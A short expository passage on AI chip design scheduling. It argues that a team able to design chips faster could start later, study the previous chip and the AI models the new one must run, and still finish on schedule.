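A company that can design chips faster could also start the next design later instead of finishing it sooner. A team that needs three months could wait six months after the last tape-out, examine the first working chips, and finish on the same day as a team that started immediately and needed nine. The wait would give its architects time to learn more about the previous chip and about the AI models the new one had to run.
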